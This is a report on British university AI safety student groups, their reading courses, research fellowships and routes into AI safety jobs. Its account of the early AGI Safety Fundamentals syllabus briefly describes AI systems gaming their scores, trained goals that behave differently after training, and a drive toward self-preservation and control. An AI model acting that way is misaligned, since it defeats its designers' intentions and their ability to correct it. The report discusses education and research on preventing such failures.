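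Some students were campaigning against dangerous uses of AI before 2022. In September 2020 the British branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, began a universities campaign. Healy reports in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign* that students from 12 universities came to the online launch, shortly after a public row over an algorithm used for exam grades. The campaign targeted one kind of weapon, which governments could ban without restricting other AI. The newer groups are concerned with general-purpose AI, so students campaigning with them might find it much harder to say exactly what they want banned.

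### Bristol and Nottingham

A student AI safety group can start with very little, as those at Bristol and Nottingham did. BAISC, the group at the University of Bristol, lists one organiser. It used to offer a single syllabus but now runs three reading groups: a core one for general discussion, one on technical research and one on policy. It takes its sessions from BlueDot's course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and from ARENA, a technical training programme based at LISA.

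The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative (NAISI) lists two organisers, one for technical work and one for governance. Each area has its own fellowship, which in these groups means a selective course or research placement lasting weeks or months rather than an academic post. The governance fellowship had a new curriculum for spring 2026. The technical sessions draw on the same BlueDot and ARENA material as Bristol's, and the governance sessions draw on another BlueDot course.

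The two groups' websites have almost the same headings and, in places, the same sentences, so one group probably copied the other or both used a common template. Reusing material makes sense for volunteers who are also studying, because a new organiser with a mostly ready-made syllabus and website mainly has to book a room, find some students and lead the discussion. But it also means that students at different universities read much the same arguments, chosen by a few people elsewhere, and a gap in the original course may be repeated wherever the course is used.

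The Nottingham group is a student society affiliated with the students' union and advised by members of the faculty, according to Lloyd Rhodes Brandon, a co-founder who leads its governance work. Both forms of support could help it last. Academics usually stay at a university longer than students, so an adviser could help a new committee get started. Rhodes Brandon is studying part-time for a master's degree in policy research, with a focus on catastrophic AI risk. He says he has convinced several people to pursue careers in AI safety, which would be a good result for a small group.

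### Durham, Cardiff and Scotland

*Our Programs*, from the Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI), describes introductory seminars for people with no technical background, reading groups where anyone can present a paper, talks by visiting experts, and help with dissertations and fellowship applications. The group also offers to put academics in touch with funders and other researchers. Its social events include pizza nights, pub quizzes and board games, and the organisers call building a community their most important goal. Durham SU's *AI Safety Initiative*, the group's students' union listing, says that members have published at leading AI and law conferences and taken part in MATS, a competitive research mentoring programme.

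A leaflet from about October 2025 shows how DAISI presented the subject to students choosing a research project. It opens with an international call for limits on AI, which more than 300 prominent people had signed, then gives four reasons to work on AI safety: career openings, funding, unexplored research questions and useful preparation for a project. It encourages students to "get in early" and never mentions extinction. This is a sensible way to interest an undergraduate who needs a dissertation topic, but as a result some people who come to the group's events may be more interested in AI research than worried about catastrophe.

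Other groups are more direct about the risks. AI Safety Cardiff University, which is free to join, promises discussions of why powerful AI might be hard to control and "how it could go very badly wrong". Members can apply for an introductory fellowship. At St Andrews, three students founded an AI safety hub around early 2024 and planned a seven- or eight-week programme. One of them, Parth Goyal, told the student newspaper that existential risk was a critical part of the subject (Ramillon, *AI Safety Hub Launched in St Andrews*).

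Edinburgh's group is almost as old as those in Oxford and Cambridge. The AI Safety Hub Edinburgh was hosting talks by October 2022, when David Krueger spoke. The group listed 14 talks in its first 14 months, including several by well-known American researchers. It lists a talk by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio in March 2024, then none until 30 September 2025. Three more followed in October. The list may be incomplete, since the group also holds weekly discussions. If the talks did stop, the 18-month gap is about what one would expect when the original organisers leave and finding replacements takes a while.

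Edinburgh students have also had a society called BAIS, which met weekly in a pub to discuss AI that benefits humankind. It based its discussions on problems facing local organisations, so it belongs with the general AI societies rather than the groups concerned with catastrophe. Warwick AI is also a general society. It is free to join, provides computing resources for student projects, and held a panel on AI safety at its 2025 summit.

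### Which groups are active

| University | Group | Founded | Activities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, Imperial, King's, LSE | Effective altruism groups | Not known; all running by 2023 | Reading groups and retreats, with AI as one of several causes | Arcadia Impact |
| Bristol | BAISC | Not known | Core, technical and policy reading groups | BAISC |
| Cardiff | AI Safety Cardiff University | Not known | Talks, discussions, introductory fellowship | AI Safety Cardiff University |
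| Durham | Durham AI Safety Initiative | Not known; running by 2025 | Seminars, reading groups, talks, research support | DAISI |
| Edinburgh | AI Safety Hub Edinburgh | By October 2022 | Weekly discussions, talks, introductory fellowship | AI Safety Hub Edinburgh |
| Nottingham | Nottingham AI Safety Initiative | Not known; running by spring 2026 | Technical and governance fellowships | NAISI |
| St Andrews | AI Safety Hub | About early 2024 | Planned programme of 7–8 weeks | Ramillon |

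Safe AI London is the clearest case of a dormant group. In March 2026 *In-person AI safety communities* also listed two older groups as inactive, the Oxford AI Safety Reading Group and the Cambridge Long View Initiative (formerly the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative). Students in those cities now have OAISI and CAISH. The directory rated Durham's group very active and Edinburgh's active. It is unclear whether the St Andrews programme ran a second time, because the article about it dates from its launch.

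The directory lists no AI safety group at Manchester or Glasgow, and none is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the directory also omits the groups at Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff. An apparently older version listed Bristol's as a new group without a website. A small society can easily start, meet for a year and close without appearing on a national list, so any count of British groups is likely to miss some and include others that have stopped meeting.

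## How courses and events bring students in

Students usually get involved in an AI safety group in small steps. Joining a mailing list at the freshers' fair requires no commitment, and a talk or social takes an evening. A reading group lasts several weeks, the more selective courses require an application, and students who enjoy a course may go on to a research project. Organisers planned it this way. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a student who led the Oxford group for a year, explains that talks and socials were meant to attract people, the interested ones would choose to join reading groups and research projects, and the group would then speed up their careers.

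### First contact

OAISI recommends that newcomers sign up for its weekly mailing list, then come to an event, then talk to a member of the team over coffee, on a walk or in a quick call. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) holds a start-of-term social at the Meridian office, where students can hear about the term's courses and research programmes, according to its *CAISH Start-of-Term Social RSVP*. Students who miss it can go to CAISH's *Weekly Social*, which also welcomes newcomers.

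In the first weeks of the academic year, these groups compete for members with every other society, including general AI societies that could easily attract students worried about AI risk. In October 2025 OxAI, which OAISI had left the year before, invited freshers to a games night, a *Terminator* film event and other activities. The booking page, OXAI's *Freshers 2025* (2025), lists 60 people as having attended.

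Oxford's student organisers came to doubt that talks were worth the effort. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, published by the founders in September 2022, says that much of the value of their talks seemed to come from the socials afterwards. A later organiser found that the keenest members were happy to come to a social without a talk, and concluded that two or three talks would have been enough. One would have been too few, because Oxford's first term is so busy that students often miss events in its first two weeks. OAISI may have reached the same view, since none of seven events on its public calendar in spring 2026 was a talk. Two were pub socials, three were pizza picnics and two were drop-in sessions for students applying to summer programmes.

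An organiser of Oxford's effective altruism socials writes in *Running EA Oxford Socials* that having vegan pizza and drinks ready before guests arrived "dramatically improved retention". The organiser puts this down partly to competence, since people relax when they aren't wondering where the pizza is. AI Safety Cardiff University also promises free food.

### Selective courses and CAISH's Fast Track

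The fellowship that OAISI ran in early 2025 took only two hours a week. Fellows met in groups of five to eight with a paid facilitator, who brought printed readings and snacks. They did all the reading during the session, so they didn't have to prepare. The first three weeks covered the overall case for worrying about advanced AI. Fellows then had to be accepted again to continue for another three weeks, on either technical work or governance.

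CAISH expects a greater commitment from participants. In the Lent term of 2025, its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* took three to five hours a week for six weeks, divided between workshops, reading, assignments and socials. It began with one to three compulsory introductory workshops. CAISH called this stage "Context Loading", after the information that an AI model takes in before it answers. In the next stage, "Inference Time", participants chose from workshops and lectures given by academics and professionals. Some workshops involved programming in Python and others dealt with policy. Participants had to attend at least four to complete the course.

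The workshops covered two questions on which specialists disagree: when AI might surpass people in every relevant field, and whether sanctions on the semiconductor industry would ease or worsen the race between the major powers. Participants also looked at how researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, and whether formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, could make AI safer.

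CAISH let participants continue to the second stage only if they had attended the introductory workshops and done the assignments satisfactorily, and it warned that some would not get through. It is not publicly clear how many people applied that term or how many CAISH turned away between the stages.

The course was open to students, working professionals and academics. Applicants did not need a background in AI, although some experience of machine learning helped on the technical track. All the workshops took place in Cambridge, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) offered to consider paying the fares of Londoners who could not otherwise come. It also provided dinner or snacks, depending on the time. The application form asked for a CV and encouraged people to write their own answers, because CAISH had found that language models often made applications worse.

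In August 2026 the students' union listing for Cambridge AI Safety Hub still included a six-week course called the Fast Track.

Finishing a course helps a student get into the next programme. *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* (2026) invited people who had "taken a first step into AI Safety" to apply for short, intensive training camps, one of them in the UK. A BlueDot or university course counted as a first step, as did attending a local group's events. CAISH also invites its student fellows to its *Overnight Workshops*, two weekends a year with professors and professionals, and pays for food and accommodation.

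### How a Cambridge reading list spread

Many of these courses descend from AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in Cambridge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2020 the city's only regular AI safety activity was a group that discussed papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas.

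That November Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to compile a structured reading list, and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge organised a course around it. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it between January and March 2021. Ngo led five of them, and the other five were led by Evan Hubinger, whose 10 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction made news in 2026.

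The course moved online because of the pandemic and grew quickly. For the summer 2021 round, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators. Someone who had earlier tried and failed to build a similar course later concluded that the Cambridge course worked largely because its organisers used existing articles instead of writing their own.

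By the end of 2021 participants were reading for roughly two hours a week and then meeting for 90 minutes in groups of four to six. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the first week covered what AGI might be and when it might arrive. The second week covered the central argument. Participants read examples of AI systems that had found ways to score well on a task without doing what their designers wanted, which specialists call outer misalignment. They then read a paper co-written by Hubinger on inner misalignment, in which training can produce a system with a different goal from the one intended, even if its designers choose exactly the right score. That goal earns high scores during training but may lead the system to behave differently afterwards. A chapter by Nick Bostrom covered the drive towards self-preservation and control that Hinton also warns about.

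The third week's readings described how such failures could add up to a catastrophe, and the next three weeks covered possible remedies. These included training AI on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, having AI systems debate each other and studying the insides of neural networks. After a week on governance, participants had about a month for their own project. The organisers also wrote a separate governance curriculum for people planning careers in policy.

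### BlueDot Impact in 2026

The course outgrew the Cambridge group, and in 2022 its organisers founded BlueDot Impact to run it. Their first AI safety course under the new name had 400 participants. BlueDot Impact moved to London in 2023, then its headquarters moved to San Francisco in 2026. It has raised $71 million, employs 20 people and plans to employ 50 within a year. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people, or 12,000 by another of its counts.

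Most people now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour online course that runs over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator. For those who want to go further, BlueDot lists courses on frontier AI governance, technical AI safety and biosecurity, and a 30-hour technical project with a mentor. It also offers a two-hour introduction that people can do alone. BlueDot runs in-person programmes too, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

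| Course | Length | Total time | Group size | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | 7 weeks, then an optional project | About 25 hours before the project | About 5 | Application |
| OAISI's fellowship, early 2025 | 6 weeks | 12 hours, including reading | 5–8 | Application, and a second acceptance after 3 weeks |
| CAISH's Fast Track, early 2025 | 6 weeks | 18–30 hours | Not known | Application, and a filter after the introductory workshops |
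| BlueDot's AGI Strategy, 2026 | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 hours | About 8 | Application |

The content has changed along with the audience. The 2021 course was mostly about technical research, whereas BlueDot Impact's 2026 course begins with the race between developers and ends with participants making a plan to contribute. One unit now covers loss of control alongside authoritarianism and the biological misuse of AI. BlueDot aims the course at experienced professionals, people about to enter the field and newcomers who are serious about "making big moves", more than at curious first-years.

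First-years are more likely to meet the material through a student society. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) allows societies to use and adapt the curricula without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and run the course under their own name. BlueDot also supplies discussion documents and facilitator guides, and would like to hear how many people finished and whether there were "any standout participants". A student in a reading group at a British university could therefore come to the attention of an organisation in San Francisco without applying to it.

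### The case for university groups

The idea that universities deserved special effort gained support in 2022, when an appeal for more AI safety groups circulated in the effective altruism movement. Students were still choosing careers, and most, including most of those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. A reading group could attract dozens of students, and an organiser with a couple of hours to spare could advertise EA Cambridge's online course.

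The effective altruism group at Imperial College London ran a weekly reading group for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing, and gave away more than 100 books. Its director, the doctoral student Francis Rhys Ward, also lectured on long-term AI risk in a university module on AI ethics.

The appeal gave the questionable advice to leave the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to appear more mainstream. This may well attract a large audience, but students ought to know what the organisers are worried about before they give up six evenings.

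A sceptic inside the movement doubted that the plan made sense. Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had recently had about 100 applicants for each technical research job. The sceptic argued that it would be hard to sustain a student community around a cause in which fewer than one member in 100 could find work, and that a dedicated recruiter might achieve more with less effort. Another organiser replied that the job adverts were vague and so attracted many unsuitable people, and that ordinary AI societies do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get.

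Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. They add that the best students sometimes go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. The survey covered people who already had such careers and left out those who came to a reading group and then did something else, so it cannot show how often a group changes a career.

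### What Oxford's numbers show

The Oxford group's September 2022 post has some of the best early figures from Britain. In their first months, the organisers held nine talks, each attended by 24 to 73 people. 65 people signed up for their version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, in 11 groups of about six. At least two people on a summer bootcamp at Redwood Research had not heard of AI safety or effective altruism before attending the Oxford events that spring.

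The organisers thought that recruiting through an interest in AI brought in more technical students than recruiting through effective altruism had. On average, 69 per cent of those at the talks had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, as did 57 per cent of those who signed up for the course. The post has no matching figures for the earlier events, so the comparison rests on the organisers' judgement. Georgia Tech in the United States had a similar experience. About 30 of the 33 people on its course in early 2022 had no previous contact with the effective altruism group that ran it.

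Nine talks of that size make between 265 and 608 attendances, but as few as 73 different people could account for all of them if the same people kept coming back. Not everyone who signs up for a course finishes it, either. In Cambridge's online round of summer 2021, 71 per cent of participants came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. At that rate, about 46 of Oxford's 65 would have done so.

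The two people at the bootcamp are better evidence, since the group evidently reached them first. But ChatGPT came out that November, so they might have found the subject on their own. A Canadian group also found its influence hard to judge. More than 50 people joined its programmes in its first academic year, but its founders report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the effect on careers was unclear, though the little evidence they had suggested it was "significant but not huge".

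The Oxford organisers later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and that their aims and thinking had changed significantly. They did not say which parts they no longer endorsed, and they made the longer document behind the post private. The attendance figures presumably still stand, since they record what happened, but a new group should be more careful about copying the recommendations.

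### Do the courses narrow opinion?

Critics suspect that groups like these gather people who are inclined to agree and then give them more reasons to. The best-known account is an American one, Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), which describes a Stanford group. Its organiser, Gabriel Mukobi, planned to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising students onwards, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Students could get free bubble tea for attending a half-hour introduction. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that the movement's online forums had become an "alternate universe" that cut out academics.

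British groups seem less wary of academics. Oxford's group has met in the computer science department, Nottingham's has faculty advisers, and the lecture at Imperial was part of an ordinary module.

The wider field has a similar problem, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Its researchers often share funders, offices and friends, which can lead them to mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is also one of the field's largest. It concedes that insularity has a practical advantage, because people who already know each other can work together quickly. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four channels through which the field's ideas spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In related work at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Shazeda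 Ahmed and her colleagues argue that anyone assessing the community's claims needs to understand how it combines them with moral conviction. University courses, which are not among the four channels, pass on much of the same writing.

Free food is the weakest part of the complaint, because student societies of every kind hand out pizza and it probably doesn't persuade anyone that humanity is in danger. An all-expenses-paid weekend away could have more influence, because people make friends there and it is harder to disagree with friends.

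Selection is a more serious problem. The Oxford organisers wrote that aiming at people "interested in AI" meant that attendees selected themselves, which reduced the diversity of thought, and that they were working on it. They had moved away from effective altruism, but their audience was still narrow in a different way. Applications and mid-course filters probably narrow the range of views further, even when organisers judge only the quality of the work. A student who finds existential risk from AI far-fetched is unlikely to do the assignments, so the discussion loses the person most likely to object.

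The shared reading list has a similar weakness. None of the core readings in the late 2021 curriculum set out to show that the worry was mistaken. A former participant pointed out that the required readings on misaligned goals were based on the assumption that AGI would have large-scale goals, which the participant had not noticed until an article raised the question. Ngo agreed and changed one of the readings. Curricula should improve through feedback like this, but in this case it came from someone who had already taken the course.

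There is limited evidence of how the course affected people's opinions. Only 83 of the 168 participants in the summer 2021 round filled in the feedback form. Of those who answered the question about AI risk, 42 per cent were more concerned than before, 5 per cent were less concerned and 49 per cent had not changed their minds. Either good arguments or one-sided reading could explain this result. At least one respondent came away critical of the field, calling it "too insular" and saying it needed to talk to other disciplines.

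Organisers reply that a group open to everybody tends to serve its members poorly. The Cambridge paper discussions failed both beginners and experts until the beginners had their own course. In Oxford, the later organiser tried to attract philosophers, social scientists, economists and engineers at once, and felt that the group did a mediocre job for all of them. A common syllabus also gives newcomers something specific to criticise. Mukobi told his interviewer that he understood the concern about cultishness. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free workshops on existential risk for students, told website visitors that they were right to be sceptical. OAISI said its fellowship was for people who wanted to "evaluate the case" as well as for those already worried.

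This is a good reason to have a beginners' course, but it doesn't explain why the course should include so few critics. BlueDot's 2026 syllabus does have a section on objections, but it comes near the end of the fourth of five units, after participants have spent most of the course on the case for concern. A British group could easily improve on this by assigning Kapoor and Narayanan in the first fortnight, or by inviting one of the critics who work at Oxford. This might even attract a bigger audience, since the UCL debate of February 2024 probably drew more people than any of Oxford's nine talks.

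## Research programmes and the route into jobs

People who finish an introductory course know the arguments about AI risk but have usually done no research on it. The Oxford and Cambridge groups try to prepare them for research through projects, bootcamps and mentoring. The smallest scheme takes one evening a week. The largest, which began as a student project in Cambridge, now pays people to do research full-time for ten weeks.

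### MARS, from application to paper

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs MARS, in which small teams work on a question that an experienced researcher has proposed. In 2025 the name stood for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students. By 2026 CAISH had changed it to Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, which is more accurate because professionals can apply too.

The 2026 cycle began with a general application, due on 3 May, and CAISH moved strong candidates to a second stage as it read the forms. In the previous round, the second stage could include a separate application to each mentor, each taking up to two hours, and mentors could then ask for interviews or tests, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. Mentors choose their own teams, and in 2025 CAISH encouraged them to withdraw if they did not find great collaborators, so a capable student could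 miss out because no project that season was a good fit.

Successful applicants work in teams of two to four. The 2026 programme consists of two to four weeks of preparation, a week together in July, then eight to ten weeks of remote work at 8 to 15 or more hours a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *MARS V*. Most of this falls in the long vacation, and people with jobs can fit it around their work.

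The week together is meant to get projects moving, and CAISH reported in 2025 that earlier mentors and participants had mostly liked it. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) told its students that the 2026 week would be in Oxford, but Purdue Computer Science's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Invitation to apply* (2026), a notice for students in Indiana, said it would be in Cambridge. CAISH had offered two possible weeks in July, so each city may have hosted one.

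After that the team meets its mentor once a week, and a research manager helps keep the project on track. CAISH estimated in 2025 that a mentor would spend about ten hours on the in-person week. If ten weekly one-hour meetings follow, the mentor spends 20 hours on the project, while a team of three working 8 to 15 hours each per week spends between 240 and 450 hours over those ten weeks. This ratio is useful because the field has few senior researchers.

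The topics range from monitoring AI models and studying what happens inside them to regulation and international agreements. CAISH expects each team to finish with a paper or at least a substantial post on a research forum. It reports that earlier participants have published at NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP, leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The number of teams that did so is not publicly known, and it is unclear whether their papers appeared in the main conferences or in the attached workshops, which are usually easier to get into.

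CAISH offered more support for the 2026 round of MARS than for the 2025 round, which it called "volunteer-based". In 2025 it already provided accommodation and travel support for the week in Cambridge, and it offered mentors $30 an hour. In 2026 it advertised more than 20 projects and promised to cover airfare, lodging, meals and visa costs, plus at least $2,000 of computing for each team. This support can bring a student from Indiana to Cambridge, but it doesn't replace a summer wage, and Purdue Computer Science told its students that MARS "isn't paid".

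### Oxford's Labs, project evenings and ARBOx

Oxford students had tried a similar model in 2022 with supervised research projects called "Labs", each of which took an expert about one hour a week. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* describes the model as effective for developing students and producing research, and as particularly valuable if the field is short of mentors. The founders published no count of finished projects.

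The idea probably continued in London after it ended in Oxford. The founders' contact address was at AI Safety Hub, and an organisation of that name later ran a programme called AI Safety Hub Labs. That programme is now LASR Labs, Arcadia Impact's full-time research scheme, in which teams of three or four write an academic-style paper with a supervisor. It lasts 13 weeks and pays a £15,000 stipend, whereas the Oxford version was something to do alongside a degree.

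OAISI still runs more casual project evenings on Thursdays, which a committee member who helped run them described as a "coworking group". They suit students who want to try a small project before applying for anything. Participants in Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI commit more time, spending five to ten hours a week on a short research project each term. The projects draw on academic philosophy rather than programming.

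OAISI's main training programme is ARBOx, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* announced the first for January 2025, between New Year and the start of term. The fourth was due to run from 28 June to 10 July 2026. The bootcamp compresses the five-week ARENA course into two weeks. Participants build a small language model from scratch, learn methods for studying its internal workings and how developers train models on human feedback, and reproduce one or two published papers. They have lectures in the morning and program in pairs in the afternoon, with help from teaching assistants.

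The course is free, and OAISI houses participants who don't live in Oxford. Applicants need basic linear algebra, some Python and some knowledge of AI safety, such as from an introductory course. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) warns that many more people meet the technical requirements than there are places. OAISI also planned a second stream for people who would rather run projects, assess grants or explain AI risk to the public, because it thought such careers were probably underrated, but dropped it before the course began.

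*Deco's Quick takes* is a participant's account, which Anthropic's model Claude helped to edit. Deco, a software developer with little background in this kind of mathematics, found the material "an entirely different universe" and writes of imposter syndrome. Deco went on to ARENA itself the same summer, and people commonly do several of these programmes on the way to a job.

### ERA and its student origins

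The ERA fellowship in Cambridge is the clearest case of a student project becoming a professional institution. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, started it during the pandemic as a summer research fellowship within the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which was founded in April 2021. At the end of 2022, ERA, then short for Existential Risk Alliance, took over the fellowship as a separate non-profit, and CERI went back to being a student group. The fellowship has grown since then, but CERI appears to be inactive.

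More than 60 per cent of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. The 2022 cohort worked on nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change as well as AI. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) describes the 2023 fellows, who worked on the same risks. Shiralkar told the college that she wanted research to change something in the world rather than just sit in a journal. Some fellows would publish, but that was not the main aim.

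Entry has been very competitive. About 650 people applied for 24 places in 2022 (under 4 per cent were successful), and in 2023 ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants (about 5 per cent). One reader of ERA's announcement complained that unsuccessful applicants had spent hours on long forms, and suggested a shorter first round, with feedback for those who came close. A past applicant disagreed, saying that writing a proposal had made them clarify a vague idea and would have been worthwhile even if they had been rejected. ERA's team said that it had designed the form partly to teach applicants about the field.

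The fellowship now covers only AI, in three tracks: technical safety, governance, and technical governance, which includes ways to check that companies follow rules. Fellows have an hour-long call each week with an outside mentor. ERA lists mentors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

ERA's next round will be harder to combine with a degree than its last. It runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, so an undergraduate at Cambridge would miss a whole term, and ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells students to arrange a break from their studies. The previous round, which C2D3's *ERA* advertised within the university, ran from July to September. ERA still accepts anyone over 18 and may well run summer rounds again, but its call for applications in August 2026 invited "researchers and entrepreneurs, including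 PhD students" and did not mention undergraduates.

| Programme | Length | Time | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAISI project evenings, 2025 | Weekly in term | 3 hours a week | Pizza and project ideas |
| ARBOx, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Full-time | Lunch; accommodation for people from outside Oxford |
| MARS, summer 2026 | 2–4 weeks' preparation, 1 week in person, 8–10 weeks remote | 8–15 hours a week or more | Travel, lodging, meals and computing, but no pay |
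| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full-time | £10,000, travel, visa and working-day meals |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000, food, office space and flights |

### Where former members work

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers. Three are at the UK AI Security Institute and one is at Apollo Research. Two work at RAND, an American research organisation. Four are listed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but ERA reports elsewhere that one has since moved to Microsoft. Others are at think tanks, universities and a large funder.

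ARBOx is newer and has a shorter record. OAISI reports, without giving numbers, that alumni have become researchers and engineers at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and EleutherAI, started doctorates, or joined LASR Labs or the competitive mentoring programme MATS. A writer who had taught on the course knew of at least four alumni on selective fellowships in late 2025: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one on Anthropic's own programme.

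These lists show that people can go from a student group or a short course to a serious job, but an applicant cannot use them to estimate the odds. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and its list names 27, fewer than one in seven, whom it chose because they work on AI risk. In an earlier post about six alumni, ERA wrote that the post was not intended as proof of its impact and that readers should not treat the six as a representative sample.

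### The missing comparison group

Even a complete list of fellows' later jobs would not show what they would have done without the programme. Suppose a programme takes 30 people and 18 of them later work in AI safety. If 15 of those 18 would have done so anyway, the programme changed three careers, although it could truthfully report that 18 fellows went into the field. To estimate how many careers a programme changed, someone has to follow similar people who did not take part.

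This problem is worse for more selective programmes, because admissions staff look for ability and commitment, which also help people get jobs. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who had taught at both ARENA and ARBOx, applies this point to the four ARBOx alumni. The research manager suspects that all four had a very good chance of winning their fellowships without the course, because the programmes select people in similar ways. On this view, much of such a course's value is that a place on it shows the next programme that somebody has already checked the applicant.

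Lester, OAISI's president in 2025–26, who had worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, called that story "at best incomplete". In the course's surveys, participants agreed strongly that it had helped them develop technical skills (an average of 9.15 out of 10) and rated the benefit to their reputation much lower. He thought much of the value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get by studying alone. But he conceded that what people report at the end of a course can mislead, and said OAISI was following up with participants after six months.

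The follow-up should show whether the enthusiasm lasts, but it has no comparison group, because everyone in it took the course. ARENA has come closer, according to a member of its staff, who said that it had compared applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out and found that attending made a difference. This is the right kind of evidence, since the two groups should be similar. However, ARENA has not published the analysis, and the staff member admitted that the signal attendance sends to employers might alone explain the result. If a course only moves one good candidate ahead of another for the same post, it helps that candidate without adding anyone to the field.

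Fellows' own testimony has similar limits. Iyngkarran Kumar, a Durham graduate on ERA's list, said it was "highly likely" that he would not have had his job at the time without the fellowship. He is well placed to judge how he got that job, but he might well have entered the field without the fellowship. He had already taken an introductory AI safety course, organised a reading group at Durham and written his dissertation on the internal workings of neural networks.

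Many fellows seem to have been as committed when they arrived as when they left. In 2022, fellows at Cambridge and at similar programmes at Stanford and in Switzerland estimated their chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 80 per cent at the start and did not measurably rise by the end. Only about 25 people's answers could be matched between the first and last surveys, and an average of 80 per cent leaves little room for an increase. Still, if fellowships mainly attract people who are already committed, their value must come from making those people better at the work or quicker to reach it. At a Chicago fellowship that summer, about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the subject, and its organiser saw a dramatic rise in how important they thought it was. A programme meant to change people's careers might do better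 to admit more beginners, even if its alumni's careers look less impressive as a result.

Larger programmes have not reliably measured their effect on participants either. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places at MATS in summer 2026. MATS surveys its alumni about its effect on them, but warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply and that the answers are "not a controlled estimate".

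A programme could fairly test its effect on people's careers by admitting its strongest applicants as usual, filling the last few places by lottery among applicants it rated equally, and asking everyone in the lottery about their work three years later. With 30 places a year, it would take a long time to collect enough people, so ERA, OAISI and CAISH would probably have to pool their results. None of the three is known to have run such a test.

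### Whether to work for the AI companies

Some of these routes lead to jobs at the companies whose race to build advanced AI the students fear. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* uses rough judgement to sort programmes into stages, with ARENA and LASR Labs in the middle and MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships in the last. Anthropic reports that over 40 per cent of the fellows in its earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from the company.

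80,000 Hours, the careers charity founded in Oxford, has the widest reach of any adviser among these students. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) holds that some roles at frontier AI companies may be among the best for reducing risk and that others might be extremely harmful. It advises readers to examine both the role and the company, and to be willing to leave. Its main argument for joining is that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside the companies. Researchers there can study the most capable models before release, which academics usually cannot, and any method they find can go straight into the product.

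Critics reply that this work also helps the company. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways but also easier to sell, and a respected safety team reassures customers, regulators and nervous recruits. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* concludes that the harm outweighs the benefit. Working at a company can also change people's views. Someone who joins to restrain it makes friends there, owns shares in it and may slowly adopt the company's view of the race.

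A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* objects that careers advice gave some of the most ethically motivated people "a green light to go for the companies", when they might once have put up with the low pay and insecurity of academic life. In the commenter's view, universities then lost people who could have criticised the industry independently or advised governments about it. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to flag the riskier jobs on its board or list them separately. That would take very little effort, and it would suit an organisation that itself calls some of those jobs potentially very harmful.

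Defenders of working at AI companies point to people who made good use of their time there. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. It says there are dozens of such cases. They show that a job at an AI company need not be permanent, but this is another list of successes, which leaves out employees who meant to raise concerns and never did, and those whose work mostly made the models better.

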